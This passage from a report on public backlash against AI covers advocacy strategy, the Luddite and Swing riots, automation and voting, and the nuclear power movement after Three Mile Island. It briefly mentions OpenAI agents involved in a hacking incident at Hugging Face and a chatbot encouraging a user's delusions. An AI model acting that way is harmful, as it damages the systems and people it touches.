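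The data center campaigns illustrate this worry. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) welcome the local debates but fear that they distract people from the growing power of AI companies. Even campaigners who want a broad movement can therefore find that its most popular cause is different from their own.

McCoy replies that fights over jobs, surveillance and data centers all stem from a few unaccountable executives and investors gathering too much power. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) also recommends mobilizing people around harms that affect their own lives, and concludes that this creates the conditions for regulatory change. Safety advocates may have little to lose by trying this, since existential risk came last among the public's AI concerns in a 2025 poll that Transformer cites. But a coalition against unaccountable executives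 could agree on breaking up large companies or taxing them, and neither would require anyone to test a model. Safety advocates would have to bargain for testing, with fewer supporters than most of their partners.

The industry could also take over the movement. A critic in the PauseAI discussion cited the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress set up to restrain the American railroads and which the railroads arguably came to use against their competitors. AI companies might likewise win seats on the body that decides which research is allowed, then ban everyone else's. Another participant replied that even this would slow the race more than no rules would. That may be true, but it would also make the surviving companies harder to regulate later. Companies could also take over a regulator that experts had designed in private, so the example is a reason to choose board members carefully,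 whether or not the public demanded the regulator.

Leicht objects only to protest movements that somebody builds. He argues that politicians don't much care about the votes of 5,000 protesters, but treat them as a sign of what millions of others think. That sign is worthless if an outside group recruited and funded the protesters. He believes the Senate voted against a freeze on state AI laws in 2025 partly because the opposition was plainly real. If safety groups had spent the previous year organizing that opposition, supporters of the freeze could have dismissed it as astroturf (a fake grassroots campaign).

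Safety groups have since given their opponents something to use against them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that some were sponsoring social media posts and working with influencers. One eight-week fellowship required creators to devote 60 percent of their content to AI's effects on society. But sponsorship doesn't always ruin a cause, as the success of the union-backed campaign for Medicare shows. Politicians who distrust a protest can also check independent polls. Sponsorship is probably most damaging when polls don't support the protesters, so it is riskier for a campaign about extinction than for one about regulating AI companies.

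The last argument concerns the radical flank, the most confrontational part of a movement, which can help or hurt its moderates. Leicht grants that, in much of the research, vocal activists can help moderates if people see the two groups as clearly separate. He doubts people would see them that way in AI safety, because the public knows little about the field, and the protesters and policy experts may share funders. He expects that journalists would cover the protests and opponents would blame the experts for whatever went wrong.

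British climate protests offer some evidence. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, which made it unpopular. Rogers told Transformer that the blockades still made insulation a much more prominent issue, and that moderate groups then used this prominence to win policy changes. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a randomized trial in Britain that tested the effect of reading an article about such protests. Readers were more likely to name the environment as a top national problem and slightly more likely to support climate policies. They were less likely to call themselves environmentalists, and the article had no measurable effect on their concern about climate change.

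So disruption can apparently help a policy while making its supporters less popular. That is mildly encouraging for protesters, but it doesn't settle Leicht's point about whether officials will still listen to experts. A case closer to his point is that of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that hired the campaigner John Sherman to lead its public engagement. It parted with him little more than two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want AI shut down. The center distanced itself quickly, but it lost the head of its public outreach.

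Rogers warns that violence can bring down a whole movement. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, but no group can control everyone who shares its fears. Transformer argues that organizing makes attacks less likely because it gives angry people something else to do. It points out that decades of climate activism have not produced the violence against oil executives that one might have expected. This is reassuring, but one movement is weak evidence about rare events.

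Leicht would rather see many narrow groups, each representing people with a specific interest in AI, such as artists or workers. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Such a group is hard to take over and can cause the safety experts only limited embarrassment. In practice, his proposal is closer to McCoy's coalition than their disagreement suggests, because both would rely on people who care about something other than extinction. They differ mainly over whether those people should campaign in the name of AI safety.

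### Rules written after a crisis

McGuire worries less about public pressure than about Congress ignoring it. The longer lawmakers wait, he argues, the more likely they are to write rules in a hurry after a crisis. Those rules might fail to protect Americans and still devastate the country's AI industry. He wants Congress to act early by letting the government test advanced models before release, as it does medicines, and by limiting the government's use of AI to watch citizens.

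But acting early means acting before voters insist on it, and Bricmont said she could not do that without more public support. Following McGuire's advice would therefore require some organized pressure now to avoid a great deal of it later. Also, if Leicht is right that AI policy goes out of date quickly, a testing law passed in 2026 might require tests for the wrong dangers by 2030 unless it let a regulator change the tests.

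A law that passes quickly after an accident can still be one that was drafted carefully beforehand, since legislators with little time are likely to use whatever draft is ready. They may have very little time. Peters and Hogwood found that government reorganization peaked with public concern or just after it. Da Rui and Fournes likewise list a ready-to-use technical framework among the conditions for a pause. Experts can therefore do much of the work before the issue gets attention, and that work would be useful even if no movement appeared.

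### Who gains from fear of AI

Luccioni and LaCroix doubt that diffuse fear of AI threatens AI companies at all. They start from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of a moral panic, in which the media exaggerate a small incident, public figures condemn some group as a danger to society, and the authorities bring in controls that often outlast the panic. The public figures Cohen described were attacking outsiders, whereas the people raising the alarm about AI include the executives and investors who sell it.

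Luccioni and LaCroix think alarm about AI serves the companies that build it. An executive who warns that a product could destroy civilization is also telling investors how powerful it is. Debate about a future system escaping control leaves less room for present disputes over water, copyright and working conditions. If governments respond with licenses and compliance procedures, large companies can afford them more easily than small ones. The vague term "AI" also helps, because it makes many different products sound like one creature with a will of its own. When AI agents developed by OpenAI were involved in a hacking incident at the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they argue, talk of rogue AI drew attention away from the company's security failures.

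Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute makes a similar point about OpenAI in the institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*. She says the company called for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above a certain threshold, which left out everything it was already selling.

This argument explains why a company might welcome vague talk about future rules, but not why the industry is spending so heavily against candidates who want regulation. Companies probably fight rules that would bind them soon, even if they like ones that would bind them someday. The effect on competition also depends on the details of the rule, as Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge. A license that every developer needs would favor large companies, but a rule that applies only above a high computing threshold would fall mainly on them. Fear of the future also hasn't distracted people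 much from present harms in 2026, when the largest organized campaigns have been about data centers.

The paper is more useful as advice to campaigners, who would do better to name a product, a company and a harm than to denounce AI in general. It recommends enforcing existing laws on negligence, consumer protection and competition, and writing new laws for specific uses. Lawmakers could have scientists review those laws regularly, as governments did under the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. These remedies suit harms like a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions, but they are less suited to a catastrophe, because suing for negligence mostly helps after somebody has been hurt.

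### A legislator with angry voters

Suppose a state senator faces 6,000 voters angry enough to change their votes. Of these, 5,000 are angry about electricity bills and data center noise, and 1,000 are afraid of unsafe AI models. These voter numbers are invented. The senator can back either a pause on new data centers or a law requiring companies to let outsiders test their most capable models before release. McGuire notes that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, including both kinds, so the choice is realistic.

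Everyone near the site can see that construction has stopped, and residents' groups spread the news. If 60 percent of the 5,000 hear about the pause and reward the senator for it, the senator would gain 3,000 votes. If the senator also lost 1,000 votes among people who wanted the construction jobs, the net gain would be 2,000.

The testing law does nothing for electricity bills, so it appeals only to the voters who fear unsafe models. If it works, it prevents a disaster, which leaves voters nothing to see. Suppose 20 percent of the 1,000 hear about the law, which gains the senator 200 votes, and advertising paid for by AI companies loses the senator 300. Backing the law then loses the senator 100 votes overall, even if it would prevent far more harm than the pause.

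Two changes would help the testing law. An organized group could tell its members how the senator voted, raising the share who hear about the vote to 60 percent. Or an accident could make another 4,000 voters afraid of unsafe models.

| Net votes from backing the testing law | 20 percent hear about it | 60 percent hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 voters fear unsafe models | −100 | +300 |
| 5,000 voters fear unsafe models | +700 | +2,700 |

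The testing law does better than the pause only if both things happen, which is why PauseAI and Social Change Lab want a movement in place before any accident. But a senator can vote for both the law and the pause, so a gain of 300 may be enough if the legislature has time for a second bill. A law copied from another state would do better still, because companies that already comply there have less reason to pay for the advertising.

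Many real voters just want somebody to do something about AI, and the pause may satisfy them. Leicht warns that politicians can answer a general demand for regulation with measures that do little for safety.

One way around the problem is to make the popular measure depend on the other one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a national moratorium on data centers that, as McGuire describes it, would end once the country had strong regulations. If those regulations had to include outside testing of frontier models, people angry about their electricity bills would be helping to pass a testing law. If the condition stayed vague, Congress could lift the moratorium in return for cheaper power.

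## Do people revolt when machines take their work? The Luddites and the evidence since

Forecasts of a backlash over jobs assume that people who lose work to a machine will act politically against it. The best-known test comes from England, where textile workers known as Luddites broke machines between 1811 and 1816, and farm laborers attacked threshing machines in 1830. Lost work helped cause both risings. But workers have lost jobs to machines many times since and have seldom rioted about it, so something else must also have contributed in 1811 and 1830.

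### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddites came from at least three trades with different complaints. In the spring of 1812, a hosier near Nottingham and a cloth finisher in Yorkshire each received a threatening letter from "Ned Ludd" (Randall, *Engines of Mischief*, 2006). One writer wanted the hosier to give full pay for properly made stockings, while the other wanted the finisher to take down his shearing frames by the end of the next week.

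| Trade | Where | What threatened it | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework knitters, who made stockings | Nottinghamshire and nearby counties | Falling pay, untrained workers and cheap stockings cut from wide cloth | The old prices and the old standard of work |
| Croppers, who finished woolen cloth | West Riding of Yorkshire | Shearing frames and gig mills, which did the croppers' work | Removal of the machines |
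| Cotton weavers, who worked hand looms | Lancashire and Cheshire | Steam-powered looms, falling pay and dear food | Removal of the looms, and cheaper food |

The knitters worked on machines themselves, usually knitting frames rented from the hosiers who employed them, and had nothing against machines in general. They objected to hosiers who used a wider frame to make cheap seamed stockings, which took little training. They also believed that a charter granted by Charles II more than a century earlier outlawed these goods and allowed people to destroy the frames that made them. Early in 1811 they only disabled the wide frames, by removing a part. When the hosiers did not give way, a crowd in the village of Arnold broke about 50 frames on March 11. Two weeks later a meeting of hosiers recommended paying the old prices, and the summer was quiet. Trade worsened in the autumn, the agreement broke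 down and the attacks resumed. According to the Victorian Web, the attackers had broken about a thousand machines by February 1812.

The Luddites' machine-breaking looks a lot like a wage negotiation. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called it "collective bargaining by riot" and traced the practice back more than a century. Knitters worked in scattered cottages and had no strike funds, so breaking the frames was an easier way to stop production than walking out. The frames were expensive, belonged to the employer and stood in villages that nobody could guard.

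The croppers' dispute was much closer to a fight between workers and machines. Old laws restricted the gig mill, which raised the nap of the cloth before shearing. Mill owners campaigned against these laws, parliamentary committees took evidence in 1803 and 1806, and the croppers lost when Parliament repealed the laws in 1809. Shearing frames then spread. From February 1812, groups of croppers with blackened faces went from workshop to workshop around Huddersfield, smashing the frames and often leaving other tools alone. By early April, most of the small masters there had lost their frames or taken them down.

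The large mills were harder to attack. About 150 men assaulted Rawfolds Mill on the night of April 11. Its owner, William Cartwright, had been sleeping there for six weeks and had strengthened the doors. He and a handful of soldiers and workmen fired about 140 rounds in 20 minutes, and two of the attackers died of their wounds. Later that month four men ambushed and shot another mill owner, William Horsfall.

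In Lancashire, anger over power looms merged with food riots and radical politics. Crowds attacked factories in daylight, and on April 24 rioters burned down a mill near Bolton that held about 170 steam looms.

The knitters turned to Parliament only after the violence. In April 1812 they collected more than 10,000 signatures within days for a bill to regulate their trade. The House of Lords rejected the bill in July.

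### The slump and the harvests

These grievances were several years old by 1811. Horsfall had installed shearing frames in 1807, five years before the Yorkshire attacks began. By then the war with Napoleon had wrecked trade. Britain blockaded the ports that France controlled, and in 1809 the United States retaliated by closing its ports to British ships, which cost Yorkshire and Lancashire an important market. By April 1812 Yorkshire merchants reported more than £1 million worth of unsold cloth. The harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor, so food became more expensive just as work became scarce.

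Binfield (2004), who collected the Luddites' letters and songs, concludes that machines were not the main threat to these workers, only the easiest one to attack. He points out that Luddism ended when the government lifted the trade restrictions, food became somewhat cheaper and some employers made concessions. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the government had also sent in soldiers and spies, as Binfield himself says, and nobody can separate their effect from that of these changes. The five-year delay in Yorkshire is better evidence that workers found the machines intolerable only once a slump came.

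Hobsbawm explains why such a delay might be common. Employers tended to bring in machines during good years, when workers could find other jobs and had less reason to fight. By the time a slump came, new operators were running the machines, and the old craftsmen could damage them but no longer bargain over their use. So calm about AI during a boom is poor evidence of how people will react in a recession.

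### How a few thousand people stayed hidden

The croppers had one of the strongest craft unions in provincial England and had been swearing members to secrecy for at least a decade. Recruits had to show they could finish cloth, which kept out spies. History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites*, by the historian Richard Jones, adds that much of the activity happened in and around pubs. This fits McCarthy and Zald's view that movements grow out of networks people already belong to. The secrecy weakened as other trades joined. In July 1812 a hatter administered the oath to a government spy at an inn in Halifax.

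Neighbors kept quiet as well. Nottingham's officials had about £2,000 to offer in rewards but admitted failure, and Hobsbawm writes that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite. Sympathy was not the only reason for this silence. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* reproduces a December 1811 notice threatening informers with death.

Estimates of the movement's size depend on who counts as a member. According to the University of Cambridge's (2012) summary of Jones's research, there were no more than a couple of thousand Luddites in an industry that employed a million, and most attacks involved four to ten people. Yet one crowd outside a mill at Middleton in Lancashire reportedly numbered 3,000, and neither of the men killed at Rawfolds worked in the wool trade. So only a few people broke machines, but many more helped, cheered or said nothing. This larger group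 matters more for a backlash in a democracy, because all of them can vote.

The government treated the attacks as a threat to the state. Hobsbawm gives the usual figure of 12,000 troops deployed against the Luddites, more than the Duke of Wellington took to fight the French in Spain and Portugal in 1808. Randall counts about 13,000 regular soldiers and, with the local militia, perhaps 35,000 men. In February 1812 ministers introduced a bill to make frame-breaking punishable by death, and it became law within weeks. Nottingham's town clerk warned that his informants would stop talking if their evidence could hang a man. In January 1813 a special court sat at York, and the authorities hanged 17 men, three of them for Horsfall's murder. The main rising was over, although frame-breaking resumed in the Midlands in 1814 and 1816.

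The Luddites won concessions mostly from small or exposed employers. Workshop owners took down their frames, some hosiers raised their prices, and the firm at Middleton announced that it would stop its looms. The fortified mills kept running. *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* (DJangi, 2025) reports that Britain had 250,000 handloom weavers around 1800 and only 7,000 sixty years later. Power looms had barely become profitable by 1811, so nearly all of that loss came after the Luddites. Weavers rioted again in 1826, but evidently a trade could almost disappear without a revolt at every stage.

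### Was it a labor dispute or the start of a revolution?

E. P. Thompson, whose *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) shaped later work on the subject, thought Luddism was always close to becoming a revolution. Malcolm Thomis saw little link between Luddism and radical politics, and described the machine-breaking as a calculated policy. Jones argues that the Luddites were privileged craftsmen defending their own status, not representatives of the working class. He says unskilled workers had lost jobs to machines long before and had little reason to join them.

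J. R. Dinwiddy's position, which Randall reports, fits the regional differences best. Dinwiddy found that the labor dispute became entangled with radical politics in the later stages in Yorkshire, Lancashire and Cheshire, but saw no sign of this in the Midlands. Randall suggests that the knitters lobbied Parliament because they still hoped it would help them, while the croppers had watched it repeal their protections, and some of them turned to murder or to plans for insurrection. Jones is probably right about who led the movement in Yorkshire, but his account does not explain why miners, a baker and a joiner joined cotton workers in attacking a loom factory. Randall argues that they did so because whole communities thought employers and the government had broken an old bargain with them.

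### What caused the Swing riots

None of this proves that machines caused the unrest, since they may have arrived in places where people were already angry. The farm laborers' uprising of 1830, whose invented leader was called Captain Swing, allows a better test. Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, had supplied up to half of a laborer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) estimates how much these machines contributed to the riots.

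Nobody had counted the machines at the time, so Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers from January 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned one, such as notices of farms for sale. They added machines listed in official surveys of farming, then compared 9,674 parishes, which together had about 3,000 incidents of arson, machine breaking and other unrest. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with at least one.

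That gap could be misleading. Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, which would hide part of the effect, or something else about a parish might have attracted both machines and riots. What Caprettini and Voth needed was a cause of machine-buying that had nothing to do with the laborers' mood, and they found one in the soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Clay parishes were otherwise similar to the rest in population, occupations and spending on the poor. But a parish with only heavy soil had, other things being equal, 0.033 fewer recorded machines and 0.214 fewer riots than a parish with none. If soil affected riots only through the machines, the effect of one recorded machine was

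$$\frac{0.214}{0.033} \approx 6.5 \text{ riots.}$$

This number overstates the effect of a single machine, because most machines never appeared in a newspaper. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those, or 11 percent, had a newspaper advertisement for one. If the same share holds elsewhere, each advertised machine stands for about nine real ones, and a single machine caused roughly 0.7 riots. This correction is crude, but the effect is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

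The method also assumes that growing wheat did not cause unrest in some other way. Caprettini and Voth checked this by showing that clay parishes had been no calmer than others before 1830. The check is reassuring but not very strong, because they could find few disturbances of any kind in those earlier decades.

The link between machines and riots was weaker where other work was nearby. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, it was only a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which laborers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. These comparisons don't use the soil method, so they are only suggestive, but they are plausible, because a thresher who could walk to a job in a mill town had less reason to riot. Voth told the American Economic Association that the more jobs technology destroys, the more a society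 needs a welfare system that shares the gains.

Hobsbawm thought the Swing rioters were probably the most successful machine breakers, because threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale. Some farmers helped the rioters by putting their machines outside for the crowd to destroy. Magistrates also helped by advising other farmers to stop using theirs, until the home secretary ordered the magistrates to protect machines like any other property.

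### Robots, votes and misplaced blame

Workers in rich democracies can protest by voting instead of destroying machines, so a modern revolt should show up in elections. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig looked for one in *We Were the Robots* (2019), which covers 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They treated a region as exposed if its workers had been concentrated in industries that later bought many robots. To rule out local causes, they predicted each country's robot purchases from purchases in other countries. Support shifted toward nationalist and radical-right parties in exposed regions and among exposed individuals.

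Those parties campaigned mainly against immigration and the European Union and hardly mentioned robots. Automation therefore changes politics, but the people it hurts often vote against something else. Ladreit's *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (2022) makes a similar observation about the United States, where research has clearly identified a backlash against globalization but not against automation.

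Learning that machines are to blame for job losses may not change people's political views. The political scientist Baobao Zhang told Americans about the threat of automation in three experiments. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), this neither reduced their opposition to globalization nor increased their support for policies to prepare workers. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the greater risk to jobs.

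*Misattributed blame* argues that the anger at globalization does have economic origins, but that people often pick the wrong culprit and so demand policies that do little for them. There are several likely reasons:

- A factory that moves to Mexico closes on a particular day, and everyone knows where the jobs went. A factory that buys robots may just hire fewer people for ten years, and those it never hires don't know who they are.
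- Politicians had been blaming trade and immigrants for decades before anyone ran for office against robots.
- Foreigners cannot vote, while the machines belong to local employers and make goods that voters like to buy.

People are also bad at judging their own risk of losing work to machines. Aina Gallego and colleagues, among others, have found little or no correlation between how easily a machine could do someone's job and how threatened that person feels.

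AI may be easier to blame than industrial robots were. It has brand names and famous executives, some of whom have publicly predicted that it will replace office workers. Employers who attribute layoffs to AI also give workers a reason to blame it, whether or not the explanation is true. Zhang's experiments predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of how people thought about factory robots than of how they would respond to a layoff notice that mentions a chatbot.

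### What people expect from AI

Newer experiments have tested reactions to AI itself. Zhang and Anil Menon gave Americans different forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but barely changed their views on when job losses would come or whether the government should respond, for example by retraining workers. The results came out in November 2025, but ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* dates the survey of 2,440 adults to March 2024, when far fewer people had seen AI do a whole job. The same forecasts might have more effect today.

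Other experiments did change people's politics. In the research described in Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), fear of automation led workers to favor higher taxes and more redistribution. These workers planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. The results probably differ because this research dealt with people's perceived risk to their own jobs, while Zhang told people about a general trend. Most people can believe in the trend without feeling threatened themselves. In a survey of Americans and Germans, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects.

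AI could increase demand for a stronger safety net without making people fearful of it or hostile to it, and that would not be a backlash in this report's sense. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had some of 1,041 British adults use generative AI. Those who used it felt no more at risk and liked the technology better, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy.

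The largest recent experiment addresses why AI has not become a strongly polarizing issue in rich democracies. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and also recorded whether they signed real petitions on Change.org. They found that people knew little about AI and automation, were widely pessimistic about their effect on jobs and wanted the government to act. People can evidently hold such pessimistic views and want government action while politics stays calm.

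Nearly eight in ten US adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, and only 6 percent expect it to add jobs, according to a poll by Gallup and Bentley University that Semafor reported in July 2026. But Free Systems found that job losses from AI had barely shown up in the national employment figures by May 2026.

National unemployment figures are a poor guide to unrest, though. Caprettini and Voth put winter unemployment in 1834 at 7.6 percent where threshing machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere. That gap of only two points, in one season and in certain villages, was associated with twice the chance of riots. Those laborers had far less to fall back on than an American programmer has, so the same gap would probably cause less unrest today. Even so, the finding is another reason to watch particular occupations and towns rather than the national average.

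### Which conditions of 1811 exist now

Programmers, translators, illustrators and junior lawyers have something to lose, as the croppers did, because they spent years learning skilled work that AI can now partly do. Few of them have anything like the croppers' union, but Hollywood's screenwriters do. In 2023 they struck, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. The media scholar Gavin Mueller, whom DJangi interviewed, calls that "a classic Luddite struggle". The strike was legal and ended in a contract, which is what the Nottingham knitters had wanted from the start.

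The machines that take people's work are harder to find than they used to be. A knitter could walk to the next village and break the frame that was undercutting him, and the hosier felt the loss at once. An illustrator can't find the software that replaced her. She could protest against a data center, but stopping one would not bring back her clients. Data centers do give people a target for their anger, but so far their opponents have mostly complained about things other than lost work, such as electricity bills.

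Opponents of AI today have far more legal channels than the Luddites did. Smith notes in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd* that laws of 1799 and 1800 had banned trade unions, and that most of the men who broke machines could not vote. Americans who dislike AI can vote, sue, strike and attend county meetings in large numbers. This makes a violent uprising much less likely but organized opposition easier, since nobody has to risk being hanged to join. The closest parallel to the repeal of 1809 would be for Congress to cancel state AI laws without replacing them. Workers who had won protection from a state legislature would then lose it because of an industry campaign, as the croppers did.

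No economic shock since ChatGPT appeared compares with losing a major export market and two harvests in a row, and companies are adopting AI during an investment boom. If Hobsbawm is right about timing, the danger comes in the next recession, when people who have lost jobs for any reason will find fewer alternatives and will have AI to blame. The Luddites had by that stage missed their chance to bargain over the machines, but American voters would still have one because they can elect a new Congress every two years. A recession in which employers attribute their layoffs to AI would therefore raise the odds of a backlash over jobs more than any further improvement in the models.

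## Do accidents create mass movements? The opposition to nuclear power

An accident, like a recession, might set off a backlash against AI. People who worry about AI often expect this, and many of them have nuclear power in mind. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and another exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986. The movement against nuclear power already existed before these accidents. Few people had noticed an earlier partial meltdown, at a reactor near Detroit in 1966. *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (Koopmans and Duyvendak, 1995) lists it among several early accidents that caused little or no protest. The comparison isn't clean, because Three Mile Island drew far more television coverage, but the 1966 accident also happened before there was a movement ready to use it.

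### The movement came first

Opposition to nuclear power began with arguments among experts and disputes over particular sites. From 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at a US government laboratory, argued that the government allowed far too much radiation. Scientists and residents around Cayuga Lake in New York fought a plant that would have warmed the lake. Larger organizations, including the Sierra Club, Friends of the Earth and the Union of Concerned Scientists, came out against nuclear power during the 1970s, according to *Historical Examples of Opposition to Technological Progress*.

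The West German movement had its breakthrough in 1975, when protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a village near the French border. French activists joined them, and the campaign eventually stopped the plant. The French movement was stronger at the time, and German groups had copied it.

In the United States, the Clamshell Alliance formed to stop a reactor at Seabrook, New Hampshire. A former organizer recalled in Waging Nonviolence (2024) that police arrested 18 people at its first act of civil disobedience in 1976 and more than 1,400 the next spring, and that some 18,000 people came to a legal rally in 1978. The authorities held the 1977 protesters for two weeks, which made the alliance nationally known. *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (Downey, 1986) describes how members quarreled over the next few years about civil disobedience and about deciding everything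 by consensus, and the alliance eventually split.

Nuclear power had also begun to decide votes. *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, by Dorothy Nelkin of Cornell University in *Resources*, attributes the Swedish Social Democrats' loss of power in 1976 to the issue. In November 1978, Austrians voted by roughly 50.5 to 49.5 percent against starting up a finished reactor at Zwentendorf. Austria's mass backlash therefore came four months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

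### How far opinion moved after Three Mile Island

The pollster Harris regularly asked Americans whether they favored building more nuclear plants. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports their answers from before and after the accident.

| When Harris asked | Supporters' lead over opponents |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly afterwards | 1 point |
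| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October and November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

Support had mostly recovered by August. It fell again when the presidential commission on the accident published its report in late October, which suggests that an official inquiry can revive alarm months after an accident. By January support had regained 11 of the 25 points it had lost.

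Americans had turned against having a reactor nearby even before the accident at Three Mile Island. In October 1978 Harris found 56 percent opposed to a plant in their own community and 35 percent in favor, a sharp reversal from earlier years. When CBS News and the New York Times repeated the question shortly after the accident, the answers had barely changed. This counts against the idea that the accident turned people against nuclear power, and it fits with the years campaigners had already spent fighting over sites.

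The accident helped the movement less than organizers had hoped. Between 1978 and the summer of 1979, the share of Americans who sympathized with it rose by only four points. Just 15 to 20 percent wanted to close every plant permanently, while 67 to 75 percent supported a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were answered. Pollsters could shift the level of opposition by 40 points by changing how much assurance about safety they included in the question. Polls of Americans after an AI accident are likely to show similar swings, and a moratorium will probably look much more popular than a ban.

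Over a longer period, the two accidents together did more damage to public support. Gallup's *Nuclear Power Plant Fears* describes a sharp rise in opposition to local plants between 1976 and 1986, while the share of people with no opinion fell from 13 to 4 percent. Forty years after Three Mile Island, Gallup (2019) found Americans evenly split on nuclear power, with 49 percent on each side. In May 2026, about three-quarters favored it in Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion 2026* (2026), a record for that firm's surveys. The last two surveys used different questions, so the gap between their results doesn't measure change. But the public can evidently come to support a technology again, even if it takes a generation.

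Most Americans rarely thought about nuclear power. *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, concludes that most people consider it only when a pollster asks. A large movement could coexist with a mostly inattentive public because a few thousand determined people can fill a construction site whether or not the average voter cares.

### Who joined a group near the reactor

The strongest evidence that an accident can create a movement comes from the towns around Three Mile Island. About 150,000 people left their homes after the accident, and groups soon formed to demand that the plant stay closed, although the area had no prominent anti-nuclear movement beforehand. The sociologist Edward Walsh, who studied the towns, called what had happened to the residents a "suddenly imposed grievance". McCarthy and Zald had treated discontent as always present, but Walsh thought it could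 also appear almost overnight.

Neal (1983), in *Resource Mobilization in the Case of Emergent Citizen Groups in Disaster*, agreed with Walsh that researchers should treat grievances as something that varies. Neal studied 17 local groups formed around actual or threatened disasters. Only four received a grant directly, and most got by on very little money. Women led 11 of the groups, and many of these women described themselves as housewives with time to spare. After a frightening event, then, people can organize locally with fewer resources than McCarthy and Zald's theory suggests.

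Most residents still did not join a group. *Social Movement Involvement in the Wake of a Nuclear Accident* (Walsh and Warland, 1983) surveyed them during the dispute over restarting the plant. Only 5 percent were undecided, yet 87 percent of those who opposed the restart belonged to no group fighting it, and 98 percent of supporters belonged to no group on their side. The 13 percent of opponents who did join could be considered a high share, since people rarely join an organization over a political opinion at that rate. But they lived beside the reactor, so we should not expect a similar rate from a national audience that watched an accident on television.

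More than a quarter of those who stayed out said they didn't know of any active group, which was the most common reason given. Those who joined were more liberal and more politically active than their neighbors, and more likely to have disliked nuclear power beforehand. The accident seems to have mobilized mainly people who were already inclined to join.

There were exceptions. Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988), in *Differential Paths to Political Activism*, compared four of the local groups. In two larger communities, people joined through friends, and many had protested before. In the other two, strangers came together because they shared a grievance. Walsh himself acknowledged that groups form more easily where "an organized protest ideology is already available" (quoted in *Emergence of Interest Groups*, 1985). Residents who had never thought about reactors could use arguments that protesters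 at Seabrook had already made.

### Why an accident without deaths frightened so many

Nobody died in the Three Mile Island accident itself. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues had already found that the number of deaths a technology causes is a poor predictor of how much people fear it. In the late 1970s they asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th. The same laypeople estimated that it killed fewer people in a typical year than almost anything else on the list.

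Slovic traced judgments like these largely to two qualities. The first is dread, which is high when people feel they can't control a hazard and think it could kill many at once. The second is unfamiliarity, which is high when a hazard is new, invisible and slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. Slovic also argued that people read an accident in an unfamiliar system as a sign of worse to come, whereas they learn little new from a train crash. Polls after Three Mile Island fit this argument. Between 50 and 75 percent of Americans, depending on the question, would not call the accident a freak event.

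Two other things made the fear worse, according to *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a utility that covers up a near-meltdown, had opened less than two weeks before the accident, and journalists kept comparing the two. The plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, denied any risk of a meltdown, and shortly afterward federal regulators said one was possible. Majorities in several polls accused the company of hiding the danger. In the confusion, 36 percent of people in one poll expected a mushroom cloud, which a power reactor cannot produce.

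Dread explains people's fear of a technology better than their support for it. *Nuclear Cognition* reports that the benefits people see in nuclear energy predict their support better than the harms they fear do. A frightening AI system that visibly cures diseases might keep its supporters after an accident, while one that people associate with layoffs and higher electricity bills would have fewer defenders.

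### The same cloud over four countries

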